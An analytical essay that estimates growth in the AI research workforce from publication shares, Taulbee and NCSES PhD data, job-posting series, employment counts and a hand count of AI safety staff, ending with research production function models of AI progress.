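Companies produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and universities produced 68.1%, according to Stanford HAI. The company share was about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China. These figures cover all companies, from chip designers to banks, and frontier labs are only a small part of that group.

OpenAlex assigns authors to institutions using the affiliation printed on the paper. When that is missing, it can infer one from the author's recent publications, so someone who has just left a university for a company may still appear as an academic. This would make the company share too low. Stanford HAI leaves out papers with unknown affiliations when it calculates the shares. The share of papers with no known country rose to 39% in 2024, probably because of changes in the database, so leaving these papers out could affect the results a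 lot.

The figure is also a share of papers, not of people. In its country statistics, Stanford HAI counts a paper once for each country involved, however many authors come from there. If it treats companies and universities the same way, a paper by one Google researcher and nine academics counts equally for both. So even a rising company share wouldn't show how many researchers companies employ.

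For frontier labs, the bigger difficulty is that many researchers no longer publish what they do. If *p*₀ is the share of a lab's researchers who publish in the first year and *p*₁ the share a year later, the number of authors grows by

$$g_A = g_R \times \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

where *g*ᴿ is the growth of research headcount. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 60 of whom publish, and doubles its research staff in a year while the share who publish falls to 30%. It still has 60 authors, and a database of papers would show no growth at all.

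No one has measured *p* for the main labs, but several signs suggest that it has fallen since 2022. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, although they released over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing how much training data they used and how long training took for several of their largest models. Developers published the training code for about half of notable models in 2020, but withheld it for 80 of 95 in 2025.

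The drop in highly cited papers may exaggerate the change. Papers from 2024 have had less time to collect citations, so the list could still shift. Stanford HAI also counts joint papers by companies and universities separately. Companies wrote six of the top 100 in 2024 without universities, but Google contributed to seven, so at least one of Google's must have been a joint paper.

Labs also differ in how much they publish. Google was the most common affiliation at ICML 2024, with 580 listings compared with Tsinghua University's 363, according to Paper Copilot. Those listings cover all of Google and may count the same person several times. Still, they show that Google continues to publish a lot, so author counts probably capture a larger share of the growth at DeepMind than at a lab that publishes little.

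Frontier labs are too small to affect the totals much. OpenAI had 500 people in research at the end of 2025, equal to just over 2% of the number of ICLR reviewers. It could have doubled or halved its research staff without visibly changing the number of AI authors worldwide. Growth in authorship mainly reflects how many people universities are training, and the labs can grow much faster than authorship for years by hiring a larger share of those people.

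## Where new AI PhDs go to work

At least 288 new AI PhDs from North American universities took company jobs in 2024, up from 280 in 2022. That number grew 15% a year from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but only 1% a year over the next two years. The total number of new AI PhDs kept growing at about the same rate, but a smaller share of them went to companies. The counts miss many graduates and stop in the summer of 2024, so they can't rule out a later rise.

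### Who answers the surveys

Most figures on new AI PhDs come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) runs every year. It covers university departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs in computer science, computer engineering or information (Zweben and Bizot, 2018). Departments fill in the survey on behalf of their graduates. The CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 141 of the 226 departments contacted took part, all but eight of them in the United States.

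The survey sorts new PhDs by research specialty. It groups artificial intelligence with machine learning and puts robotics and vision in a separate specialty, according to Inside Higher Ed. Someone who wrote a thesis on image recognition may therefore not count as an AI PhD, although many such people work at AI labs.

Departments often don't know where their graduates went. In 2025 the Computing Research Association had no job type for 578 of 2,093 new computing PhDs from US universities, or 28%, and for almost half of those from Canadian universities. These figures cover all computing PhDs, so the share for AI alone could differ.

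Stanford HAI's AI Index uses responses to the Taulbee survey to track where new AI PhDs find work. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, which republishes an earlier edition of the series, counts only AI graduates of responding departments who took jobs in industry, academia or government. Its totals are therefore well below the number of people who earned an AI PhD.

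The US government's Survey of Earned Doctorates is a census of everyone who earns a research doctorate from an accredited US institution. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs it, and graduates fill it out themselves shortly before they finish. In 2024, 91.5% completed it, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

This survey has much better coverage but a worse definition of AI, because it classifies people by the field of their degree. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 295 doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2024, up from 205 in 2022. But doctorates in data mining and machine learning, a separate field, fell from 259 to 220, so the two fields together grew only 1.05x a year. Another 1,772 people earned doctorates in plain computer science, and many of them probably worked on AI.

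NCSES introduced these detailed fields in 2021, so there is no comparable AI series from 2018. Its figures for computing as a whole go back much further and are a useful check on the Taulbee numbers, though they also miss some graduates. In 2024, about 13% of computing PhDs didn't report their plans, and 22% of those who did were still looking for a job or a place to study, according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*.

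### The flow into industry

The table gives Stanford HAI's counts of new AI PhDs by sector. Each year is the academic year that ended that summer.

| Year | AI PhDs in the three sectors | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2018 | 238 | 162 | 73 | 3 | 68% |
| 2019 | 249 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
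| 2021 | 281 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 388 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

If *N* is the number of new AI PhDs in a year and *s* is the share who go to companies, the flow into industry is

$$F = N \times s$$

For 2024, that is 442 × 0.65, or about 288. The growth factor of the flow is the product of the growth factors of *N* and *s*, so we can see which of the two changed after 2022.

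| | Growth per year, 2018 to 2022 | Growth per year, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs | 1.11x | 1.10x |
| Industry share | 1.03x | 0.92x |
| Flow into industry | 1.15x | 1.01x |

The slowdown came from the falling industry share. Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates since 2022, so Stanford HAI is nearly right that all the growth went to academia.

The number of new AI PhDs going to companies grew 1.06x a year before 2021 and 1.14x a year after, but this apparent acceleration depends heavily on the choice of dividing year. It comes from the class of 2022, in which 85 more people went to companies than in the class before. ChatGPT can't explain that jump, because those students had graduated by the summer of 2022, months before it came out.

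Falling response rates are a more serious concern. The share of departments answering the Taulbee Survey dropped from 61% in 2022 to 50% in 2024, so the later counts may be too low. If the departments that didn't answer were like those that did, about 460 AI PhDs went to companies in 2022 and 580 in 2024, or growth of 1.12x a year. CRA warns that bigger, more research-intensive departments may answer more consistently, so this correction is probably too large.

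Even 1.12x is no faster than the uncorrected growth before 2022. Correcting for response rates could hardly lower that earlier growth, because the response rate in 2018 was at least 61%, judging by the range Our World in Data gives for the years since 2004.

Later data for computing as a whole suggest a rebound. At the 63 departments that have answered CRA's survey every year since 2020, computer science doctorates rose 16% in 2025, to a record 1,351, and the share of computing PhDs going to industry recovered from 54.8% to 61.4%. Together, these imply that about 30% more people entered industry. If AI PhDs followed the same pattern, about 375 went to companies in 2025, and that number has grown 1.10x a year since 2022, which is still slower than before.

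#### From the flow to a stock

The number of new AI PhDs going to companies was flat after 2022 at around 280 a year, well above the 2018 to 2022 average of 194. We can estimate how many AI PhDs work at companies by adding up everyone in the series who has gone to one since 2010. That total was 889 after the class of 2018, 1,697 after the class of 2022 and 2,263 after the class of 2024. It grew 1.18x a year from 2018 to 2022 and 1.15x a year from 2022 to 2024.

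Both rates are probably too high, because the sum leaves out people who graduated before 2010 and so understates the starting number. It also doesn't subtract people who later left industry. Still, the number of AI PhDs at North American companies was evidently growing far more slowly than the total headcount of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why fewer went to companies

NCSES's figures confirm the change in direction, and the survey's high response rate means the change is unlikely to be a statistical accident. According to *Postgraduation trends*, 73.7% of computing PhDs with US jobs lined up in 2022 were going to industry, the highest share since at least 2004. By 2024, the share had fallen to 65.4%. These shares exclude postdocs, the temporary research positions many scientists take after a PhD.

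The number of people going to companies fell as well. Multiplying the number of computing PhDs who reported their plans by the share with jobs and the share of those jobs in industry gives about 880 people in 2022 and 800 in 2024. Over a comparable earlier stretch the number was rising: NCSES's *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* implies about 590 computing PhDs going to US companies in 2014 and 790 in 2019, or growth of 1.06x a year. (The two calculations draw the boundaries of computing slightly differently, so the levels shouldn't be joined into one series.)

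Stanford HAI says the shift toward universities challenges the idea of an academic "brain drain". I am more cautious, because graduates may have stayed in academia for lack of a good offer from a company. According to NCSES, the share of computing PhDs still looking for work or further study rose from 18.6% in 2022 to 22.0% in 2024. Among those with firm plans in the United States, the share taking postdocs also rose, from 20% to 25%.

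The industry share fell in other sciences too. Among biologists with US jobs lined up, it dropped from 67% in 2022 to 52% in 2024. Generally weak company hiring therefore seems a more likely cause than anything specific to AI. Labs may have competed harder than ever for the best-known graduates while other companies hired fewer PhDs.

#### Students who started after ChatGPT

ChatGPT may also have affected how many people train as researchers, but it is too early to see this in the number of graduates. A PhD usually takes five years or more, so most students who started in the autumn of 2023 will finish in 2028 or later. The increase in AI PhDs up to 2024 came from people who enrolled well before ChatGPT existed.

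Applications to computing PhD programs at CRA's fixed group of departments rose 1.8x, from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. The number of applicants grew by less than that if each person now applies to more programs.

Universities haven't admitted more students to match. New enrollments in computer science PhDs at these departments peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and fell to 1,446 in 2025. The Computing Research Association (CRA) suggests that the record number of degrees in 2025 may be at or near the peak, because it reflects the large intakes of 2020 to 2022. AI's share of new PhDs could still grow as the total falls. It already rose from just over 21% of new computer science PhDs in 2018 (Klein, *2019 AI report tracks profound growth*) to more than a quarter of new computing PhDs with a known specialty in 2023 (CRA, *The CRA Taulbee Survey*).

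### Industry's growing role and departing professors

About 70% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in March 2023. Using combined data on hiring, publications, computing power and large models, they also found that industry's hiring of AI professors had increased eightfold since 2006, and that companies' share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

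Their figure for PhDs in 2020 matches the one in the table above. Much of the shift toward industry happened before the ChatGPT boom. The table shows that industry's share was already 49% in 2010 and 68% in 2018.

Later data support the finding about models better than the one about hiring. Companies still release nearly all notable models, but their share of new AI PhDs peaked with the class of 2022, the last to graduate before the article came out, and by 2024 had fallen below its 2020 level. Both trends can hold because a company with enough computing power and experienced staff can dominate model-building with few new PhDs.

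Far fewer AI professors than new AI PhDs have gone to work at companies. The 2019 edition of the AI Index counted just over 40 AI professors who left US universities for industry in 2018, up from 15 in 2012, which is growth of about 1.2x a year. In 2018, about four new AI PhDs went to a company for every professor who did.

That count ends long before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether departures have sped up since. Even if departures doubled or tripled, they would add little directly to the headcount of a lab with thousands of employees. They could shrink the field in the long run if fewer professors are left to train students. Some departing professors keep a part-time university post, so both the university and the company might count them.

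### One year of graduates and one lab's growth

Anthropic grew from about 300 to 950 employees in the year to November 2024, an increase of about 650. All companies combined hired 288 recorded AI PhDs from the class of 2024. Even if all of them had joined Anthropic, they would have made up less than half of that increase.

The recorded number is too low, so it makes sense to try a more generous one. Doubling it to allow for the departments that didn't respond, and then assuming that 28% of AI PhDs had unknown jobs, gives

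$$\frac{288}{0.50 \times 0.72} = 800$$

Anthropic can have hired only a fraction of the 800 new PhDs, because Google, Meta, OpenAI, chip designers, banks and every other company that hires AI specialists also draw on that group. All 800 together could cover Anthropic's growth.

Most of the people Anthropic added that year may not have been researchers. Under the low and high assumptions used earlier for its research staff, it added between 80 and 225 researchers. That is 10% to 28% of the generous estimate of 800, or 28% to 78% of the recorded 288. A very attractive employer could hire a share at the bottom of this range, but not at the top, because so many other companies were hiring too. If Anthropic's research staff grew that fast, many of the new researchers must have come from outside the pool of new AI PhDs.

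The largest alternative to hiring new PhDs is hiring people who already work in AI. This group includes many years of graduates, so a company that hires from it can grow much faster than it could by hiring only each year's new graduates.

Other sciences also produce many people with suitable mathematical training. NCSES's figures imply that about 1,300 new PhDs in the physical sciences, mathematics and statistics took jobs at US companies in 2024, more than four times the recorded number of AI PhDs who did so. Only some would want to work on AI or be good at it, but a few hundred a year would matter a great deal to the labs.

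Labs can also hire people without a doctorate, especially as research engineers. The number of US master's graduates in AI-related software fields rose 82% between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which is 1.35x a year. That category is much broader than AI research, since it includes majors such as computer programming and applied mathematics. The increase still suggests that the supply of junior engineers grew far faster than the supply of PhDs.

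Some AI PhDs who join companies don't become researchers. Among computing PhDs with jobs lined up in 2024, 65.5% expected research and development to be their main activity. This figure covers all sectors, including university teaching jobs, so the industry share may well be higher. But research and development at a software company can also mean building ordinary products. Counting every AI PhD who enters industry as a new AI researcher therefore overstates how many researchers come from AI PhD programs, and a count limited to AI PhDs also misses researchers who trained as physicists or stopped at a master's degree.

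### What the surveys leave out

Neither survey covers people who earned their PhDs outside North America. Chinese labs recruit heavily at home, and DeepMind can hire from European universities, so their growth could have sped up without appearing in these figures. American labs also hire people with foreign doctorates.

The data also lag behind hiring. The AI Index published in 2026 only covers students who graduated by mid-2024, and Anthropic alone has added more than 4,000 employees since then.

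The published figures also don't identify the graduates who join frontier labs. NCSES asks for the type and location of a graduate's employer, but its tables group all companies together, so they don't distinguish a job at OpenAI from one at an insurance company. The closest available evidence is location. The share of computing PhDs with firm plans who were heading to the western United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, fell from 44% in 2022 to 38% in 2024. We would expect that share to rise if Californian labs were taking many more new graduates, although an extra hundred hires at the labs could have been too few to offset cuts at the region's much larger technology companies.

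## Job postings and employment data across industry

In 2025, 2.6% of US job postings asked for AI skills, up from about 1.5% in 2022. The share grew 20% a year after 2022, up from 13% a year over the previous seven years. Most of these jobs involve using or selling AI, so the increase shows little about the number of researchers. The US government also counts employed computer research scientists, and growth in their number rose only from about 4% a year before 2022 to 5% a year after.

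### How a vacancy becomes an AI job

Lightcast, a labor-market data firm, supplies the job-posting figures in Stanford's AI Index. It collects postings from more than 51,000 websites, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and counts a posting as an AI job if the employer asks for at least one skill on a list of AI skills. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2025) gives the list's main categories, which include machine learning, computer vision, robotics, generative AI and AI ethics. O'Kane (2024) calls this way of counting AI jobs a "basket-of-skills" approach and notes that the OECD has used it too.

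Two invented postings show how broad the category is:

| | AI lab | Furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | Research scientist | Marketing manager |
| Main work | Develop new ways to train language models | Plan advertising campaigns |
| Skills listed | Deep learning, reinforcement learning, Python | Budgeting, market research, generative AI |
| AI skills | 2 | 1 |
| AI job? | Yes | Yes |

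Counts of AI job postings include jobs outside research. A lab's posting for a researcher adds one to the total, and so does a retailer's posting for someone who can use a chatbot to draft advertisements.

Indeed searches for keywords anywhere in a posting, so it counts even more postings as AI-related. Indeed Hiring Lab examined several hundred thousand postings from the year to June 2025 and sorted them by the words around each mention of AI. About 52% concerned building AI or using it directly. Another 14% described AI tools that the employer used for recruiting, and about 25% gave no clear context. In food preparation, 95% of the AI mentions were about recruiting, so Indeed's count of AI postings can include jobs that involve no work with AI.

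Lightcast's figures also suggest that most AI postings are not for people who build models. Nearly all machine-learning researchers write code in Python, but only 258,674 AI postings listed it in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is 26% of the year's AI postings, which total about 994,000 when the state figures are added up, and it is down from 30% in 2024. Some research postings may omit Python, but many of the postings that list it are for data analysts or ordinary software engineers.

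The 994,000 postings are also nearly twice the 519,000 AI development workers in CSET's narrow count for the United States. Employers probably did not advertise nearly two AI development jobs in a year for every person already doing one.

### The AI share of US postings

Stanford HAI's charts of the Lightcast series start well before 2018 but give an exact figure only for the latest year. Lightcast also revises earlier years, so a year's value can differ between editions. The table combines four editions, including Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). In the last column, the values before 2025 are calculated from the percentage increases in Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026).

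| Year | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | – | About 0.6% |
| 2021 | 1.7% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 2.0% | – | About 1.5% |
| 2023 | – | 1.6% | 1.4% | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 1.8% | About 1.7% |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 2.6% |

If growth was steady between 2015 and 2022, the share in 2018 was about 0.9% on the latest figures.

Combining figures from different editions can give badly wrong growth rates. Using the 2024 edition's 2.0% for 2022 and the 2026 edition's 2.6% for 2025 would give growth of only 1.09x a year, less than half the growth on the revised series.

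The revised series shows faster growth after 2022, but about four-fifths of the increase since then came in 2025. The share grew only about 1.05x a year from 2022 to 2024, slower than before ChatGPT, and then 1.55x in 2025. Like the surge in conference papers, the acceleration came years after ChatGPT's release.

Changes to the list of skills explain little of the jump. Hatton and Lowney report in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* that Lightcast added a group of skills for AI agents, systems that take actions on their own. These skills appeared in 0.06% of postings in 2024 and 0.23% in 2025. Even if none of those postings asked for any other AI skill, leaving them out would lower the 2025 growth only from 1.55x to 1.47x.

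Employers' growing use of general terms matters more. The share of postings that matched Lightcast's broad "artificial intelligence" category rose from 0.94% in the 2025 edition to 1.70% in the 2026 edition. The share that asked for machine learning, which is closer to research, rose only from 0.92% to 0.99%. Revisions to the data may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because it is so large.

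#### From shares to numbers

The 994,000 AI postings in 2025 were 1.5x the roughly 658,500 in the previous edition's state totals for 2024. Dividing the 2025 count by the AI share gives the total number of postings that Lightcast collected:

$$\frac{994{,}000}{0.0256} \approx 39 \text{ million}$$

The number of AI postings grows faster than their share over long periods because the total grows too. CBS News' *Job listings looking for people with AI skills are rising fast* reports that AI postings grew nearly 29% a year over 15 years, while all postings grew 11% a year, according to an analysis of Lightcast data by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. US employment grew much less than 11% a year, so more online advertising or wider data collection must account for much of the growth in postings. Dividing 1.29 by 1.11 removes that effect and gives growth in the AI share of about 16% a year,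 about the same as over the past decade.

Another series, which starts in January 2018, comes from University of Maryland researchers who use a language-processing model to find AI jobs among postings from the data firm LinkUp. By April 2025, the number of US postings that required AI skills had risen 448%, according to slides from the investment firm BOND. That is an average of 1.26x a year, but the two end points can't show whether growth changed in 2022. Postings for IT jobs that didn't require AI fell 9% between January 2018 and April 2025.

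Part of the increase comes from more employers asking for AI skills. The share of firms with at least one AI posting on Indeed rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Most firms that start asking for AI skills are not starting a research team.

### The hiring slump and the choice of start year

AI postings fell during 2023, the year OpenAI doubled its staff and Anthropic more than tripled its own. Lightcast's *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* (2024) reported that the AI share of job postings fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. Stanford HAI attributed the drop to fewer postings from leading AI firms and a smaller proportion of technology roles at those firms. OpenAI and Anthropic together added about 600 people that year, far too few to noticeably change a total of hundreds of thousands of postings.

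Indeed's data show the slump and recovery in more detail. At the end of 2025, AI postings were 134% above their February 2020 level, while total postings were 6% above, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The June 2026 figures and the size of the 2022 peak come from a later update by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

| Date | All postings (February 2020 = 100) | AI share | AI postings (February 2020 = 100) |
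|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 100 | 1.9% | 100 |
| Early 2022 | 160 | 3.3% | 278 |
| December 2025 | 106 | 4.2% | 234 |
| June 2026 | 101 | 5.9% | 313 |

(The 1.9%, 278 and 313 are calculated from the other numbers. The 278 fits Indeed Hiring Lab's description of AI postings as having almost tripled by March 2022.)

AI's share of job postings reached a record in December 2025, although employers were posting fewer AI jobs than in early 2022. The share was higher only because other postings had fallen even more. By June 2026, the number of AI postings had probably passed its previous peak.

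Growth up to June 2026 depends heavily on the start date:

| Start date | AI postings at the start | Growth per year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 100 | 1.20x |
| March 2022 | 278 | 1.03x |
| Late 2023 | About 130 | About 1.4x |

The late 2023 figure is rough. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that AI postings had fallen back in line with all postings by then, and all postings were somewhere between their peak of 160 and the later 106.

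How much demand for AI workers appears to have grown since ChatGPT depends on the starting date. Growth is barely visible when measured from the peak but looks like a boom when measured from the slump. Both comparisons include the general rise and fall in hiring along with any change specific to AI. Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* (2025) similarly points out that someone who looked only at 2022 and 2023 would think demand for AI skills was falling fast.

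February 2020 is the fairest of the three baseline dates because it predates the pandemic hiring boom and the slump that followed. But comparing against it doesn't give a growth rate for the years before ChatGPT, because postings were already falling from their peak when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

#### Technology jobs

The recovery has been much weaker in technology, where most AI researchers work. In December 2025, technology postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. They grew 1.07x a year, compared with 1.16x for AI postings across all occupations. Total technology postings were still 34% below their February 2020 level.

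Software development postings grew 14% in the year to April 2026, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). In June, software development postings were still about 27% below their February 2020 level. The shortage of ordinary software jobs may have made it easier for the labs to hire experienced engineers, but postings don't show who took which job.

### Narrower counts of AI jobs

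Counting AI occupations instead of AI skills excludes most marketing managers and other workers outside AI whose job postings mention AI skills. Hatton and Lowney found that AI occupations made up 0.3% of US postings in the first quarter of 2026 and accounted for 7% of what they call AI adoption. The other 93% came from existing occupations whose postings now include AI skills.

In 2025, 0.3% of the 39 million postings would be about 116,000. Even this is probably far more than the number of research vacancies, since most people with "AI" or "machine learning" in their job title are engineers who build products. At OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business is AI, research made up only 7% and 12% of openings, respectively, in March 2026.

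The two percentages also imply that about 4% of all postings asked for AI skills in early 2026 (0.3 divided by 0.07), well above the 2.6% for 2025. Both percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be from 3.3% to 5.4%. Indeed's AI share rose quickly in the same months, so a large increase is plausible. Most of the increase would have come from people adding AI to existing work.

A count of postings for AI research scientists alone would be better, but the published series don't separate them. At least a fifth of Indeed's postings in scientific research and development mentioned AI in December 2025, but these can't substitute for that count because they can include jobs that use AI to research something else, such as a chemist's job using machine learning to screen molecules.

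### Counts of people in work

A few sources estimate how many people already work in AI or computing research:

| Source | Who it covers | Growth per year before 2022 | Growth per year after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Computer and information research scientists in the US | 1.04x | 1.05x |
| LinkedIn | AI talent as a share of US members | Under 1.10x for 2019 to 2025 as a whole | – |
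| Zeki Data | Research and engineering staff at ten companies | – | About 1.2x |
| CSET | AI development workers in the US | – | – |
| Hand count | Technical AI safety staff | About 1.3x | 1.15x to 1.26x |

CSET's estimate is for a single date, so it gives no growth rate.

#### The official count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has an occupational category called "computer and information research scientists", for people who study fundamental problems in computing. It counted about 31,700 of them in 2018, 36,500 in 2022 and 40,300 in 2024. If the growth rate from 2018 to 2022 had continued, there would have been about 39,200 in 2024. The actual count was 1,100 higher, a difference that could easily be survey error.

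This occupation includes specialists in security, databases and hardware, whose numbers may have little to do with AI. It also misses many AI researchers. Employers choose an occupation for each worker when they fill in the Bureau's survey, and they could just as well classify a "Member of Technical Staff" who trains language models as a software developer or a data scientist. If labs mostly choose those categories, they could double their research staff with little effect on the count.

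The estimates also combine about three years of surveys to get a large enough sample, so sudden changes show up late. The 2024 figures still include some employers' answers from 2022. The data are good evidence against a rapid increase in computing research as a whole, but weak evidence about AI research.

#### Professional profiles

LinkedIn identifies AI talent from the skills and jobs that members put on their profiles. Stanford HAI reports that 1.1% of American men and 0.6% of American women on the site counted as AI talent in 2025. That is far too many people for most of them to be researchers.

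The AI talent share grew more slowly in the United States than in many other countries. Stanford HAI's chart shows the 15 countries where the share grew fastest from 2019 to 2025, and the smallest increase among them was 75%. Stanford HAI says the share rose at least that much in every country in the sample, but the chart supports this only for those 15. The United States isn't among them, so its share probably rose by less than 75%, or less than 1.10x a year. The number of AI workers grew faster than the share if LinkedIn's membership also grew.

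Profiles are easy to change, which makes growth since ChatGPT's release especially hard to interpret. A software engineer who adds "generative AI" to a profile in 2023 may be doing the same job as in 2022. Job seekers have the strongest incentive to make such changes, and the technology slump gave many people a reason to look for work.

LinkedIn also tracks the ratio of the hiring rate for AI talent to the overall hiring rate. In the United States, that ratio rose 24.7% in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of the AI Index, and 9.0% in 2025, according to the 2026 edition.

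The ratio can rise without any increase in AI hiring. If employers hire 10% of AI workers and 10% of all workers in one year, then 10% of AI workers but only 8% of all workers the next, the ratio rises 25% with no change in AI hiring. Overall US hiring was weak in 2024 and 2025, which may explain part of the increase.

Zeki Data's count, cited earlier in the comparison of DeepMind with its rivals, comes closest to measuring research headcount because it selects people by their jobs rather than by the skills they list. If its 23% annual growth since 2022 refers to people employed, the ten companies' research and engineering staff grew far more slowly than total headcount at OpenAI or Anthropic.

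### A hand count of AI safety staff

AI safety covers technical research and policy work to prevent harm from AI. One person's attempt to count the field by hand found about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 (growth of 1.4x a year). The technical part doubled from 300 to 600 (1.26x a year), while policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500 (1.7x a year).

The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to list organizations, then estimated each one's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. The 2025 list has about 70 technical organizations and a little under 50 others. They include university research groups, government institutes and teams inside frontier labs. The compiler described the final number for each as an intuitive guess.

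The list uses the same staff count for each organization in every year since it was founded. DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 technical safety researchers in 2025, so it is also listed with 30 in 2010, the year it started. This makes the early totals too high and growth look slower than it was.

Adding up the 2025 list by founding year gives about 135 technical staff in 2018, 400 in 2022 and 620 in 2025. By this count, growth slowed from 1.3x a year before 2022 to 1.15x a year after. The 2022 figure is a third higher than the original estimate of 300, partly because the newer list includes groups the first one missed. Some of the apparent doubling since 2022 therefore comes from better searching.

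Technical safety staff has probably grown at a rate between these two since 2022. The 1.15x rate excludes hiring at organizations that already existed in 2022, and the 1.26x rate starts from a count that was too low. Neither is faster than the 1.3x rate for the earlier period, but that rate is based on a handful of organizations and the same unrealistic assumption about their size.

Some readers thought the count was too low, and others thought it was too high. One, who worked in academic AI safety, argued that it covered people at organizations known for safety work but missed many academics, including those at Chinese institutes. Another, who worked at a research center listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. A third noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising as the compiler found more groups, and suggested that the current total might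 be 50% to 100% too low for the same reason.

In the comments, one reader asked why the policy list included DeepMind but not other labs with similar teams, and the compiler agreed to add more of them. The technical list counted 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low, and another believed that DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. The compiler had estimated the frontier labs' numbers partly from their research agendas and papers, and had tried to include only teams that worked on safety full time, so the list would leave out researchers who split their week between safety and making models more capable. If the three labs had twice as many safety researchers as listed, the technical total would rise from about 620 to 705.

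## Researcher numbers in economic models of AI progress

Economic models of AI research treat people and computing power as separate inputs, so hiring explains only part of the growth in research effort. Spending on computing power has grown 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI, faster than the staff of either company. Headcount has also become a weaker measure of research labor since 2025, because AI agents now do some of the work. Estimates of how many researchers those agents are equivalent to differ by a factor of ten.

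### From researchers to progress

A research production function is an equation for how fast a company or field produces new ideas. The rate depends on how much work researchers do, how much computing power they have for experiments, and what they already know. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu write it as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

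Here *A* is the quality of a lab's algorithms and *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a year. *K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labor, and *F* combines them into research effort. The constant *θ* sets the scale. An exponent *λ* below 1 means people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If *φ* is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. With *φ* at 0.5, for example, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as good gets half the percentage gain from the same effort.

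Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress, because they share the same computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is the number of researchers and *K* is computing power. Twice as many researchers then make progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If they also duplicate some work, with *λ* at 0.8, they make progress 1.36 times as fast.

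How much extra researchers help depends on how easily labor can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which enters *F* as follows:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight *γ* sets the importance of computing power. When *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of chips to test their ideas on. The table gives research effort after a lab hires more people without adding computing power, assuming the two inputs have equal weights.

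| *σ* | Twice as many researchers | Ten times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47x | 4.6x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.8x |
| 0 | 1.00x | 1.0x |

If the number of researchers doubles, *σ* makes little difference unless it is close to zero. It matters far more for a tenfold increase, which is closer to what could happen if AI systems were also used as researchers.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

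Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between people and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If a lab keeps its costs down, it will use more computing power per person as chips become cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it does so reveals *σ*:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

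*H* is human labor, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computing. If wages rise tenfold relative to computing prices and computing power per person rises 100-fold, *σ* is 2.

Whitfill and Wu's headcounts came from PitchBook, a market-research firm, and covered all staff. They calculated wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years from financial statements, dividing total staff costs by headcount. For other years and companies, they estimated wages from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They took computing prices from chip rental rates.

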